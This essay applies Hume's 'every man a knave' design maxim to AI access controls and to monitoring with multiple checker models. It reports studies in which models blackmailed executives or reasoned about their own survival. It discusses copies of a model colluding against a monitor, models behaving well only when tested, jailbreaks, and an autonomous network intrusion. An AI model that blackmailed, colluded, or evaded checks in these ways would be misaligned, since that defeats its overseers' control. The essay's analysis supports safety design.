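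So symmetry doesn't justify assuming knavery, but it is still useful for questioning why someone trusts one group more than another. A lab that expects some of its customers, but none of its staff, to misuse a model should be able to explain the difference.

The enterprise argument is presumably the one about the builder, that people design rules to deal with conflicting interests. It is still useful as advice on how to test a rule. A bank should test a new safe by having someone try to break into it, however honest its customers are. But that test doesn't determine how much the bank should spend on the safe.

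The increasing costs argument, or quasi-risk aversion, seems the strongest of the four. Where harm grows faster than the power abused, the arithmetic is hard to dispute. But Brennan and Buchanan move rather quickly from monopolies to institutions in general. They assume that people value institutions for the goods and services they help to provide, and that demand for these goods falls as the price rises. That makes the loss from a monopoly grow faster than the output withheld, but it does not show that the harm from every abuse of a ministry or an email account grows in the same way. A designer has to check this for each power. Even where it holds, the argument justifies giving the worst case extra weight rather than assuming it.

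Kogelmann's "crowding out" probably refers to Brennan and Buchanan's claim that bad conduct drives out good, as bad money does in Gresham's law. In their example, each of two people gains an extra $1 by cheating if the other cooperates and an extra $20 if the other cheats. Someone who values another person's dollar at ten cents might give up the $1 but would not give up the $20. Such a person would cooperate only if they expected about 90% of others to cooperate. If 15% of people were selfish and nobody could tell which, the other 85% would cheat to protect themselves.

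This argument holds only in situations like the example. AI companies might be in a similar one if each would test its models for longer provided its rivals did the same. Limits that bind every company can then help the honest ones. Wendt makes the same point about politicians, who have less reason to act like knaves when they know that safeguards will stop others from making their efforts futile. Whether controls also weaken good motives is a separate empirical question.

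Brennan and Buchanan add that power attracts people who want to abuse it. They expect political office to draw people in the same way as an auction for a monopoly, where the person who planned to exploit the monopoly most would be among the highest bidders. A designer therefore has reason to think that p is higher among applicants than in the general population. Suppose that one person in 10,000 wants to use an AI model for a serious crime, and that such people are a hundred times as likely as others to apply for access. About 1% of applicants would then be knaves. This part of the argument applies only to the people who want to direct a model, because the model itself is not drawn from a pool of applicants.

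### Screening applicants first

Looking for a better officeholder would be pointless if everyone were *Homo economicus*, because screening depends on people differing, as Brennan later emphasised. In a review of Brennan's book with Alan Hamlin, the Independent Institute credits them with breaking new ground by asking how differences in people's willingness to follow norms affect constitutional design.

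In the builder's story, A asks about reputations before calling the lawyer. How much such a check helps depends mainly on how often knaves pass it. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are knaves, and 99% of the good candidates, or 98,010, pass. If 20% of knaves pass, 200 get through, and the chance that a candidate who passed is a knave falls from 1% to about 0.2%. If knaves pass as often as good candidates, 990 get through and the chance stays at 1%.

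The difference greatly affects how much authority to grant. With the earlier numbers, the best share reaches 1 once the chance of a knave falls below about 0.5%, so a pass on the first test justifies full authority and raises the expected value from 0.245 to about 0.79. But a designer who believes that knaves pass 20% of the time, when they actually pass 99%, will also grant full authority, and the expected value will be −0.01. That designer would have done better to skip the test and grant about half.

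To measure how often knaves pass a test, we need some known knaves. Builders' customers eventually find out who took the money and disappeared, so they can check whether a good reputation predicted honesty. AI developers can deliberately train some models to misbehave and count how many a test catches. However, these models may be easier to catch than one that developed bad aims by accident and, like Hume's sensible knave, behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A pass also applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

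### When the checkers are copies

Madison's remedy for a knave in office was a second officeholder with the power and motive to stop him. A company could try the same with AI. Suppose that one AI agent requests payments, and the money moves only if three AI checkers all approve. Each checker has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would make it approve a theft. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them have such a flaw is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they are copies of one model and share its flaws, the chance is 10%, so the company is no safer with three checkers than with one.

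If the agent has a 10% chance of being a knave, the best share on the earlier numbers is only 0.045. Adding three independent checkers raises it to 1, because a theft then succeeds only if the agent is a knave and all three checkers are bad. If the checkers are instead three copies of one other model, the best share is 0.45. If they are copies of the agent, they are bad exactly when the agent is, so the best share is 0.045, the same as with no checkers.

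Real copies will often fall between these extremes, since a copy told to look for theft may notice what another copy missed. But even a partly shared flaw limits how much adding checkers helps. Suppose half of each checker's 10% risk comes from one mistake in their common training, which makes all of them bad at once. The chance that all three are bad is just over 5%, and using a hundred checkers would hardly reduce it.

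Independent checkers also block more honest payments than identical copies do. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments, three independent checkers will together block about 14%, while three identical copies will block only 5%. A company that looked only at complaints about blocked payments would therefore tend to prefer the copies.

Copies of a model may also lack the motive that made Hume's checks work. As Farrant and Paganelli read him, plots among selfish people are fragile because each plotter may profit from betraying the others, as members of Parliament did when they sided with the Crown. Plots among copies could be fragile too if each copy wanted a reward for itself. But if they all wanted the same result, such as money in a particular account, none would gain by exposing the rest. They might also be able to coordinate without communicating, since each could predict the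 others' actions by considering what it would do itself.

The closest equivalent to Madison's separately appointed branches is a set of checkers that includes models from different developers, some people, and some ordinary software, such as a program that rejects every payment above $50. Models from different companies may still share flaws, because they learn from much of the same text. To find out how much protection its three checkers provide, a company would have to give them all the same attempted thefts and count how many get past all three.

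## Does distrust make people, or models, behave worse?

The calculations above treat the share of knaves as fixed. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued that the rules can change it. Laws that treat people as cheats risk destroying their goodwill towards the state, he argued, so a constitution that stops some knaves may create others. Economists call this crowding out, meaning that controls or payments that presume bad motives weaken good ones.

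Frey thought a constitution had to be strict enough to deter people from exploiting it, but should also "convey trust" towards citizens and politicians.

A strong control can be worth having despite some crowding out. Suppose that 1% of officeholders are knaves, that each does 100 units of harm when unchecked, and that a control cuts this to 20. The control then prevents more harm than it causes unless it raises the share of knaves above 5%. A weak control that cuts the harm only to 80 does more harm than good once the share passes 1.25%. Frey's objection is therefore most serious for controls that offend people and provide little protection.

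### How a control could weaken good motives

*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes two psychological processes that could cause crowding out. People who feel controlled may stop relying on their own reasons for acting well, because the outside pressure is already reason enough. They may also feel that nobody has acknowledged their good motives, which hurts their self-esteem. For example, a nurse who often stays late with frightened patients may stop once the hospital starts checking what time staff leave.

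Whether control weakens people's own motivation to behave well depends on how they see it. Frey and colleagues expect a worse effect when people have no say in the decision and when the person who imposes the control deals with them closely. A control that people find supportive may even strengthen their motivation. But a loss of motivation may also spread to conduct that the control does not cover, which matters because no set of rules covers everything a job involves.

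Their main evidence is a comparison of tax evasion in Switzerland's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978, allowing for differences in tax rates, incomes and several other factors. In the third of cantons where citizens had the most power to vote on laws directly, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average. In the third that left most decisions to elected representatives, it was about four points above. The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty had no statistically significant effect on concealment.

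This is only a correlation, and cantons with more honest taxpayers may also have been readier to let them vote on laws. It also concerns citizens, whereas Hume's maxim is about officeholders. Referendums express trust in citizens by letting them overrule their politicians. The Swiss results are therefore compatible with trusting taxpayers while designing a constitution as if ministers were knaves.

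### The Haifa fines

The most famous evidence for crowding out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents had to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explaining why.

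| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Many people conclude that the fine replaced a moral duty with a price. Bowles, in *Machiavelli's Mistake*, favours this reading, though he allows for others. He thinks parents took the fine to mean that lateness was acceptable if they paid for it. The price was also reasonable, since a babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents were rarely more than half an hour late.

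Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which parents need not have become less virtuous. The contract with the centres did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. Once the fine was introduced, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Parents tested this over the next few weeks, found that nothing else happened, and came late more often. Dropping the fine did not make them afraid of expulsion again.

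If this explanation is right, many of the parents were behaving like sensible knaves from the start, and the centres' mistake was to reveal how mild the punishment was. That would be a reason to avoid small fines, but not to avoid distrust. A lab could make the same mistake by announcing that any customer who misused a model would lose access for a day.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) described the Haifa situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. They said they would be late less with the fine in place and would return to their earlier behaviour once it ended. The study also found no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the price explanation predicts. However, it did not observe actual behaviour, and people may not know how they would respond to a real fine.

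In another of Bowles's examples, Boston's fire commissioner noticed in 2001 that firefighters tended to call in sick on Mondays and Fridays. The commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold. The commissioner responded by cancelling their holiday bonuses, and the firefighters then claimed 13,431 sick days in a year, up from 6,432.

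Bowles thinks the new policy insulted them. They may also have begun to see the 15 days as an allowance to use up, and the lost bonuses gave them a separate grievance. Even so, Bowles suspects a heavier penalty would have brought them back to work, but he doubts any penalty could have secured hard-to-measure parts of the job, such as bravery.

### Experiments on control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested crowding out in a laboratory. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum gift or leave the agent free to give any amount.

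When the minimum was 5 points, agents gave an average of 12.2 if the principal imposed it and 25.1 if the principal left them free. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. With a minimum of 20, they were 25.4 and 26.7, so the principal lost very little by imposing the stronger control. Most of the agents who responded badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

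A principal worried mainly about the worst case might still have set a minimum of 10. The minimum guaranteed 10 points from even the most selfish agent, who would otherwise have given nothing, but it reduced the average amount agents gave by 5.5 points.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the two weaker versions of the experiment four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to undermine the benefit of the minimum. In a further version, 228 people earned the same flat fee whatever they decided, and the hidden cost outweighed the benefit. People may resent control more freely when doing so doesn't reduce their pay. In another later variant, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

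Frey and colleagues also cite a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many psychological studies of rewards, which found that rewards reliably crowd out people's own motives under certain conditions. A later meta-analysis by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (2014), found that people's own interest in a task still predicted their performance when they also received a reward, but less well when the reward depended directly on the results. So rewards do not generally destroy people's own motives, although they may make those motives matter less.

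### When the monitor is the problem

Most of these experiments involve small sums and people who hold no office. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by the economist Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, comes closer to Hume's subject. It reports a field experiment, run with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers who buy everyday supplies for public offices. Government auditors had to approve their purchases. The researchers gave some officers more freedom from the auditors, some a bonus for good performance, some both and some neither.

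The officers with more freedom paid 9% less for goods of the same quality, whereas an economist who assumed they were knaves would have expected more waste or theft. The savings were larger where the auditors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but helped where the auditor did not cause delays.

Some auditors may have been slow or obstructive, and suppliers may have charged more when they expected to wait for their money. That is a simpler explanation than control spoiling the officers' motives, which the experiment does not show. Either way, the auditors were officeholders too, and a design that treats officers as knaves while trusting their auditors applies Hume's maxim only to the officers. A lab that requires human approval for everything an AI agent does should likewise ask how the approvers will behave.

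The result also depends on Punjab's auditors and on the type of purchase. Officers who buy pens and paper can waste only a limited amount, and prices are easy to compare. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about powers whose abuse could be catastrophic.

### Designing for people who comply

The philosopher Philip Pettit proposes a compromise in *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1998). An institution's designer first screens candidates and limits the tempting options open to them. Any sanctions should then suit people who are already inclined to comply, so that the sanctions support good motives instead of insulting them. The designer reserves harsher penalties for people who break the rules anyway, and escalates only after gentler methods fail.

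For example, a manager who found an odd expense claim would first ask about it. If the employee had no good explanation, the manager would ask for the money back, and only repeated or serious fraud would lead to dismissal. An honest employee who made a mistake would never face an accusation of theft.

A French city also began to fine parents who collected their children late from its day-care centres. It involved parents in planning the scheme and explained that the fine was due to the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could expel a child as a last resort. After a year, late pickups had fallen, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The city introduced all these features together, so it is hard to know which of them mattered, but the threat of expulsion at least removed the impression that a small fine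 was the worst that could happen.

Pettit's approach works best when offences are visible, frequent and small. A sensible knave passes the screening and waits for a chance to offend unnoticed, so the penalties never escalate. Escalation is also useless if the first offence does irreversible harm. A lab could reasonably give a customer a warning for a first rude or careless request, but not for using a model to release a dangerous virus.

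### Whether politics makes knaves anyway

Kogelmann had earlier rejected the standard arguments for assuming that people are selfish. But in a 2023 reply to Frey's objection, Kogelmann argues that politics itself turns people into knaves, so every constitution has to deal with them, however much trust it expresses. Kogelmann adds that constitutions with firm constraints cultivate virtue better than those without them. If both claims are true, a designer who wants virtuous politicians should plan for knaves, which is the opposite of what Frey concludes.

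Politicians can become knaves without taking bribes, for instance by promising a popular policy to win votes when they know it will not achieve what voters want. Erik Matson makes a related point in The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, which draws on Hume's remarks about parties to explain how politics corrupts people. He gives the example of the Jacobins of the French Revolution, who were so convinced that they represented the people that they executed allies who were not radical enough. Trusting them more is unlikely to have made them behave better.

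Even if politics makes people knaves, Frey could still be right that a distrustful constitution makes more of them. For example, politics might turn at least 20% of officeholders into knaves under any constitution, and a distrustful one might raise the figure to 30%. Kogelmann's reply therefore depends mainly on whether constraints cultivate virtue.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether distrust makes people behave worse. Bowles quotes Aristotle's view that lawmakers make citizens good by teaching them good habits. An official who has to declare every gift may come to see accepting gifts as wrong. But Bowles also quotes Confucius, who warned that people disciplined by punishment will try to avoid it and "never feel a sense of shame". The official may instead learn to take gifts in forms the rule does not mention. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to study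 how officials behave where the rule does not apply.

Kogelmann also cites work that disputes the evidence for crowding out, including a field test by Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (2022). Their results count against the idea that pay spoils enjoyable work, which weakens the general case for crowding out. But they provide little evidence about legal controls on officeholders, who may find being distrusted more insulting than being paid.

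### What models learn from text about treacherous AI

Frey's explanation relies on self-esteem and the wish to make one's own decisions, and current models probably have neither. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that AI systems can still behave in ways that work like trust or distrust, because they give some human inputs more weight than others and adjust their outputs accordingly. Distrust might therefore affect a model without hurting its feelings, either during training, through the text it learns from, or after deployment, through its instructions and the limits on what it can do.

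Models are trained on a great deal of writing about dangerous AI, from science fiction to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model that has learned to expect such behaviour from AI may behave that way itself when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

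Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well.

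The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Some scenarios matched the artificial documents, while others came from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of those documents. The table gives the share of bad choices.

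| Text about AI in training | Scenarios matching the added documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories about treacherous AI had a fairly small effect, and only on scenarios like those in the stories, even though the model received an average of about 2,800 such documents for each matching scenario. That is far more text than any lab's permission rules would add. Stories about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook scenarios.

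The model trained without most of the text about AI also chose better than the ordinary one. This suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the result does not isolate the effect of distrust.

After initial training, developers normally train a model further to make it a helpful and safe assistant, a stage called post-training. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of initial training, the harm persisted after post-training.

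These models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than leading models, and the researchers could not afford to repeat each training run. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that ordinary further training could bring bad behaviour back, but the researchers withdrew this finding after a larger test and concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

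OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same idea on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

The versions differed as expected on multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, though the difference was smaller than in that study. In more realistic conversations it mostly disappeared. The version trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human well-being, and the version trained on good examples did better on a test of blackmail. When the versions acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document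 may help by making alignment more prominent to the model.

There is some evidence that text about AI shapes how models answer questions about AI, but little evidence that it makes capable agents treacherous. It would be premature for labs to avoid writing about how their models might misbehave, especially since engineers need that information to build safeguards.

### Controls on a deployed model

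Restricting a model's permissions does not normally change its parameters. If a company disconnects a model from its email system, the restriction may not appear in the model's input until an attempt to send a message fails. Telling a model that nobody trusts it is different, because that text becomes part of the input it uses to produce its next action.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) tested such wording on four models. Each played an assistant that reads a company's email and learns that the company plans to replace it and that the chief executive is having an affair. One version of the prompt described the company neutrally, another described colleagues who valued and trusted the assistant, and a third described an upcoming performance review and colleagues who doubted AI. Each model went through each version 200 times.

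Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail or other coercion in 41.5% of the neutral trials and 19.0% of the trials with trusting wording. The rate with distrustful wording was 37.5%, not significantly different from the neutral rate. The other three models seldom or never used coercion, so the experiment could not show whether the wording affected their actions. The wording did affect the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which discussed its own survival in 77.5% of the distrustful trials, compared with 54% of the neutral ones.

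Expressing trust may therefore improve some models' behavior, although expressing distrust did not clearly make any of them act worse. The trusting message also told the model that it was not being tested, so trust may not have caused the improvement. All the models had the same powers throughout, so the experiment did not test how a model responds to losing one.

Hryszko compares this with an earlier experiment by Gomez (2025), which did change what models could do. It gave ten models an externally controlled channel for raising concerns, and the rate of blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. Pettit would probably approve, since the channel gives a model inclined to comply an acceptable way to do it. But a designer who expects the worst would still want to limit access to the compromising emails, because a knave could ignore the channel.

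Telling models that someone is watching seems to have less effect. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers gave 11 models questions with hints about the answer and checked whether the models mentioned the hints when explaining their reasoning. Without special instructions, the models mentioned 20.7% of the hints. Telling them that they were being monitored made no significant difference. People often behave better when they know that someone is watching, but a designer should not assume that models will, or that a notice about monitoring can replace monitoring.

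The evidence so far gives a lab little reason to loosen a model's permissions for fear of offending it. With people, it is hard to impose a control without signalling distrust, since a clerk who finds a new lock on the cash drawer will wonder who suspects them. A lab can restrict a model's access and still describe the restriction in neutral or friendly terms. It also has some control over how later models' training data describes its treatment of earlier ones. If the results of Tice and colleagues hold for larger models, adding accounts of AI systems that kept to their limits would do more good than removing accounts of systems that did not.

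## Access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both versions have the same price but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while users have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. The split lets Anthropic plan for knaves among the public without putting the same limits on a hospital's security team, provided it can tell knaves from legitimate applicants.

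When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers biology questions. If the safeguards flag a harmless question, the user therefore usually still gets an answer, though probably a worse one.

*Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The average loss is small, but it is presumably larger for virologists than for physicists.

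### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Anthropic at first gave almost no one access to its new model, Claude Mythos. In March 2026, it accidentally published a draft blog post that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". By April, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

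Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

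Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, yet released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, less than three months later. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners.

Then someone found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable. Fable 5 was back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier, which sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

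### What a model can do without safeguards

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) provides strong evidence for caution. The institute, a government body that tests AI, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network was its hardest so far, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed.

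*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months on the network, working with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

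The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, and Zero Energy is only one network. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

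With the safeguards off, the test helps show what a knave could do after getting past them, which is what someone deciding how strong to make them needs to know. It can't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. The cost would deter few criminals, since $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks at the median price. But the test doesn't measure how many applicants for access are knaves.

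### Whom the rules guard against

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for people who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

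| Rule | Whom it guards against | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable sends flagged questions to a weaker model | Every user | Nobody, though approved users can switch to Mythos |
| Defense Access | People who hide who they are | Individuals with photo ID and registered organisations, once they have described their security work |
| Red Team Access | Impostors and unvetted staff | Up to 75 people per organisation, with evidence of professional testing and background checks |
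| Specialized Access | Even most professional testers | Up to 25 people per organisation, after a review involving the US government |
| Bans on extortion, mass destruction of data and other harms | Every user in every tier | Nobody |
| Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for monitoring | Approved users who turn out to be knaves | Organisations with an exemption |
| No work for outside customers without separate approval | Customers of approved users | Firms that keep customers from directing the model |

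The tiers mainly rely on screening. The bans are closest to Hume's maxim because they treat everyone as a possible knave. Few honest users would need an exception to them.

Individuals such as independent researchers can also get Defense Access, which includes Mythos, although the November announcement invites organisations to apply. In April, Anthropic admitted only a small group of organisations. By November, it would consider anyone with a paid account, a passport and a good description of their security work, though only for defensive tasks. An identity check does not reveal a sensible knave's intentions, but it means the knave risks their reputation by misusing the model, and the stored prompts give Anthropic a chance of noticing misuse.

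All of these rules concern users, so they do little about a model that attacks someone on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did in a July test.

### A hospital applies

Suppose a hospital's twelve-person security team hears of a flaw in the software that runs its infusion pumps. An engineer asks Fable to show whether an attacker could use the flaw to change a patient's dose. The safeguards flag the request, and Opus 4.8 gives a less useful answer.

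The hospital has an Enterprise subscription, so the owner of its account applies for everyone. The owner shows photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number. In the application, the owner describes the team's work and attests that staff need more than a password to log in and that the hospital replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

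Once Anthropic approves, an administrator assigns the new access to the twelve people, and the doctors and accountants keep Fable. This follows least privilege, the computer-security rule that a program or user gets only the access its task requires. The engineer can then ask Mythos to check the flaw, though Anthropic warns that safeguards may still block some permitted work.

The team needs Red Team Access to attack the hospital's whole network as a criminal would. The hospital must prove that it has a security programme, name the team's leader, and show the team's skill with certificates, published work or a past report. It must also run background checks, and someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. Decisions are meant to take two weeks, but high demand is slowing reviews. The hospital can use Defense Access while it waits. If it relies on outside testers,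 their firm must apply instead.

Anthropic's restrictions still prevent some honest work. The team could not use Mythos to test whether the hospital's own appointment system would stay up under a flood of traffic, because Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier. In a September email to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) said it would also keep blocking ransomware development, whatever the applicant's status.

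Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Using the access to serve outside customers without approval is also grounds for removal. A hospital whose application fails keeps Fable and can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic enforces some of these conditions through software. For example, an account cannot use Defense Access with an API key that lasts longer than a week. But the hospital only has to attest to its background checks, and unless Anthropic verifies some of them, that requirement does little to constrain a dishonest hospital.

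### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. In an account of the programme's progress, OpenAI says it wants safeguards that "rise with capability" and faster routes for legitimate defenders.

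OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes three levels of access for GPT-5.5, one of the company's earlier models. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get more precise ones that allow work such as malware analysis. Penetration testers and red teams can apply for a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its skill in cybersecurity, the work it plans and the account it will use. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion could favour a large security firm over a hospital that mostly protects its own patients.

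Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Some safeguards still apply to them. The help page gives no deadline for decisions and no procedure for withdrawing access. But the terms participants accept are part of their services agreement with OpenAI, so breaking them would be a breach of contract.

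OpenAI can restrict users it flags as potentially high risk without cutting them off, because it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from them. This is a little like Pettit's plan to escalate penalties gradually, and is just as weak against a sensible knave.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitors would be more likely to notice ten suspicious requests than one. Still, a model's refusals alone are unlikely to be enough to prevent misuse.

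### The cost of refusing honest users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the safeguards would sometimes flag harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and most affected users were probably honest. For example, if the safeguards flag 500 of every 10,000 sessions, and only one session in 10,000 is malicious, at least 499 of the 500 are innocent. Anthropic has since changed the biology safeguards to reduce such mistakes, and approved users can report mistakes through a form.

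Approval can be quick. The security site AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, but one case is weak evidence about other applicants. Neither company states on its programme page how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users misuse their access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the screening is too strict or too lax.

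Refusing access can cost honest users far more than delaying it, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $10 million, and access to Mythos would cut that chance to 4%. Going without Mythos costs the hospital an average of $100,000 a year, or about $4,000 for a two-week wait. Making 1,000 honest hospitals wait two weeks for checks would cost them about $4 million in total, while refusing them all for a year would cost $100 million. The delay may be worthwhile if the checks stop even one serious attack.

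Small organisations are the most likely to go without these models, since many have no certified testers and nobody with time to apply. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Access rules are probably only part of the reason, but they could make the imbalance worse, which is the objection Vermeule calls jeopardy. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends giving money, expertise and open-source tools to weaker defenders, such as small businesses and municipal water systems.

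Anthropic replies that most defenders do not need to direct Mythos themselves. It considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model, while someone who receives only a patch or security alert can do much less harm. In August, it began working with partners to put Mythos 5 inside security products that hospitals and utilities already use. It also let its own product, Claude Security, use Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and suggest patches, which a person must approve. A further $35 million in credits will help secure open-source software.

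This suits routine work such as patching, but it is less useful to the engineer with the infusion pump, who needs to ask questions that no product designer anticipated.

### Open models and stolen accounts

An attacker whom both companies turn away can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Decoder reported that such models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months in one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. If that gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026. But the institute had warned that it could not predict from its earlier measurements whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

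Restricting access therefore gives defenders time, which Anthropic said was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The benefit depends on how they use it. As Martin notes, software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, though their access to Mythos may not have been the cause.

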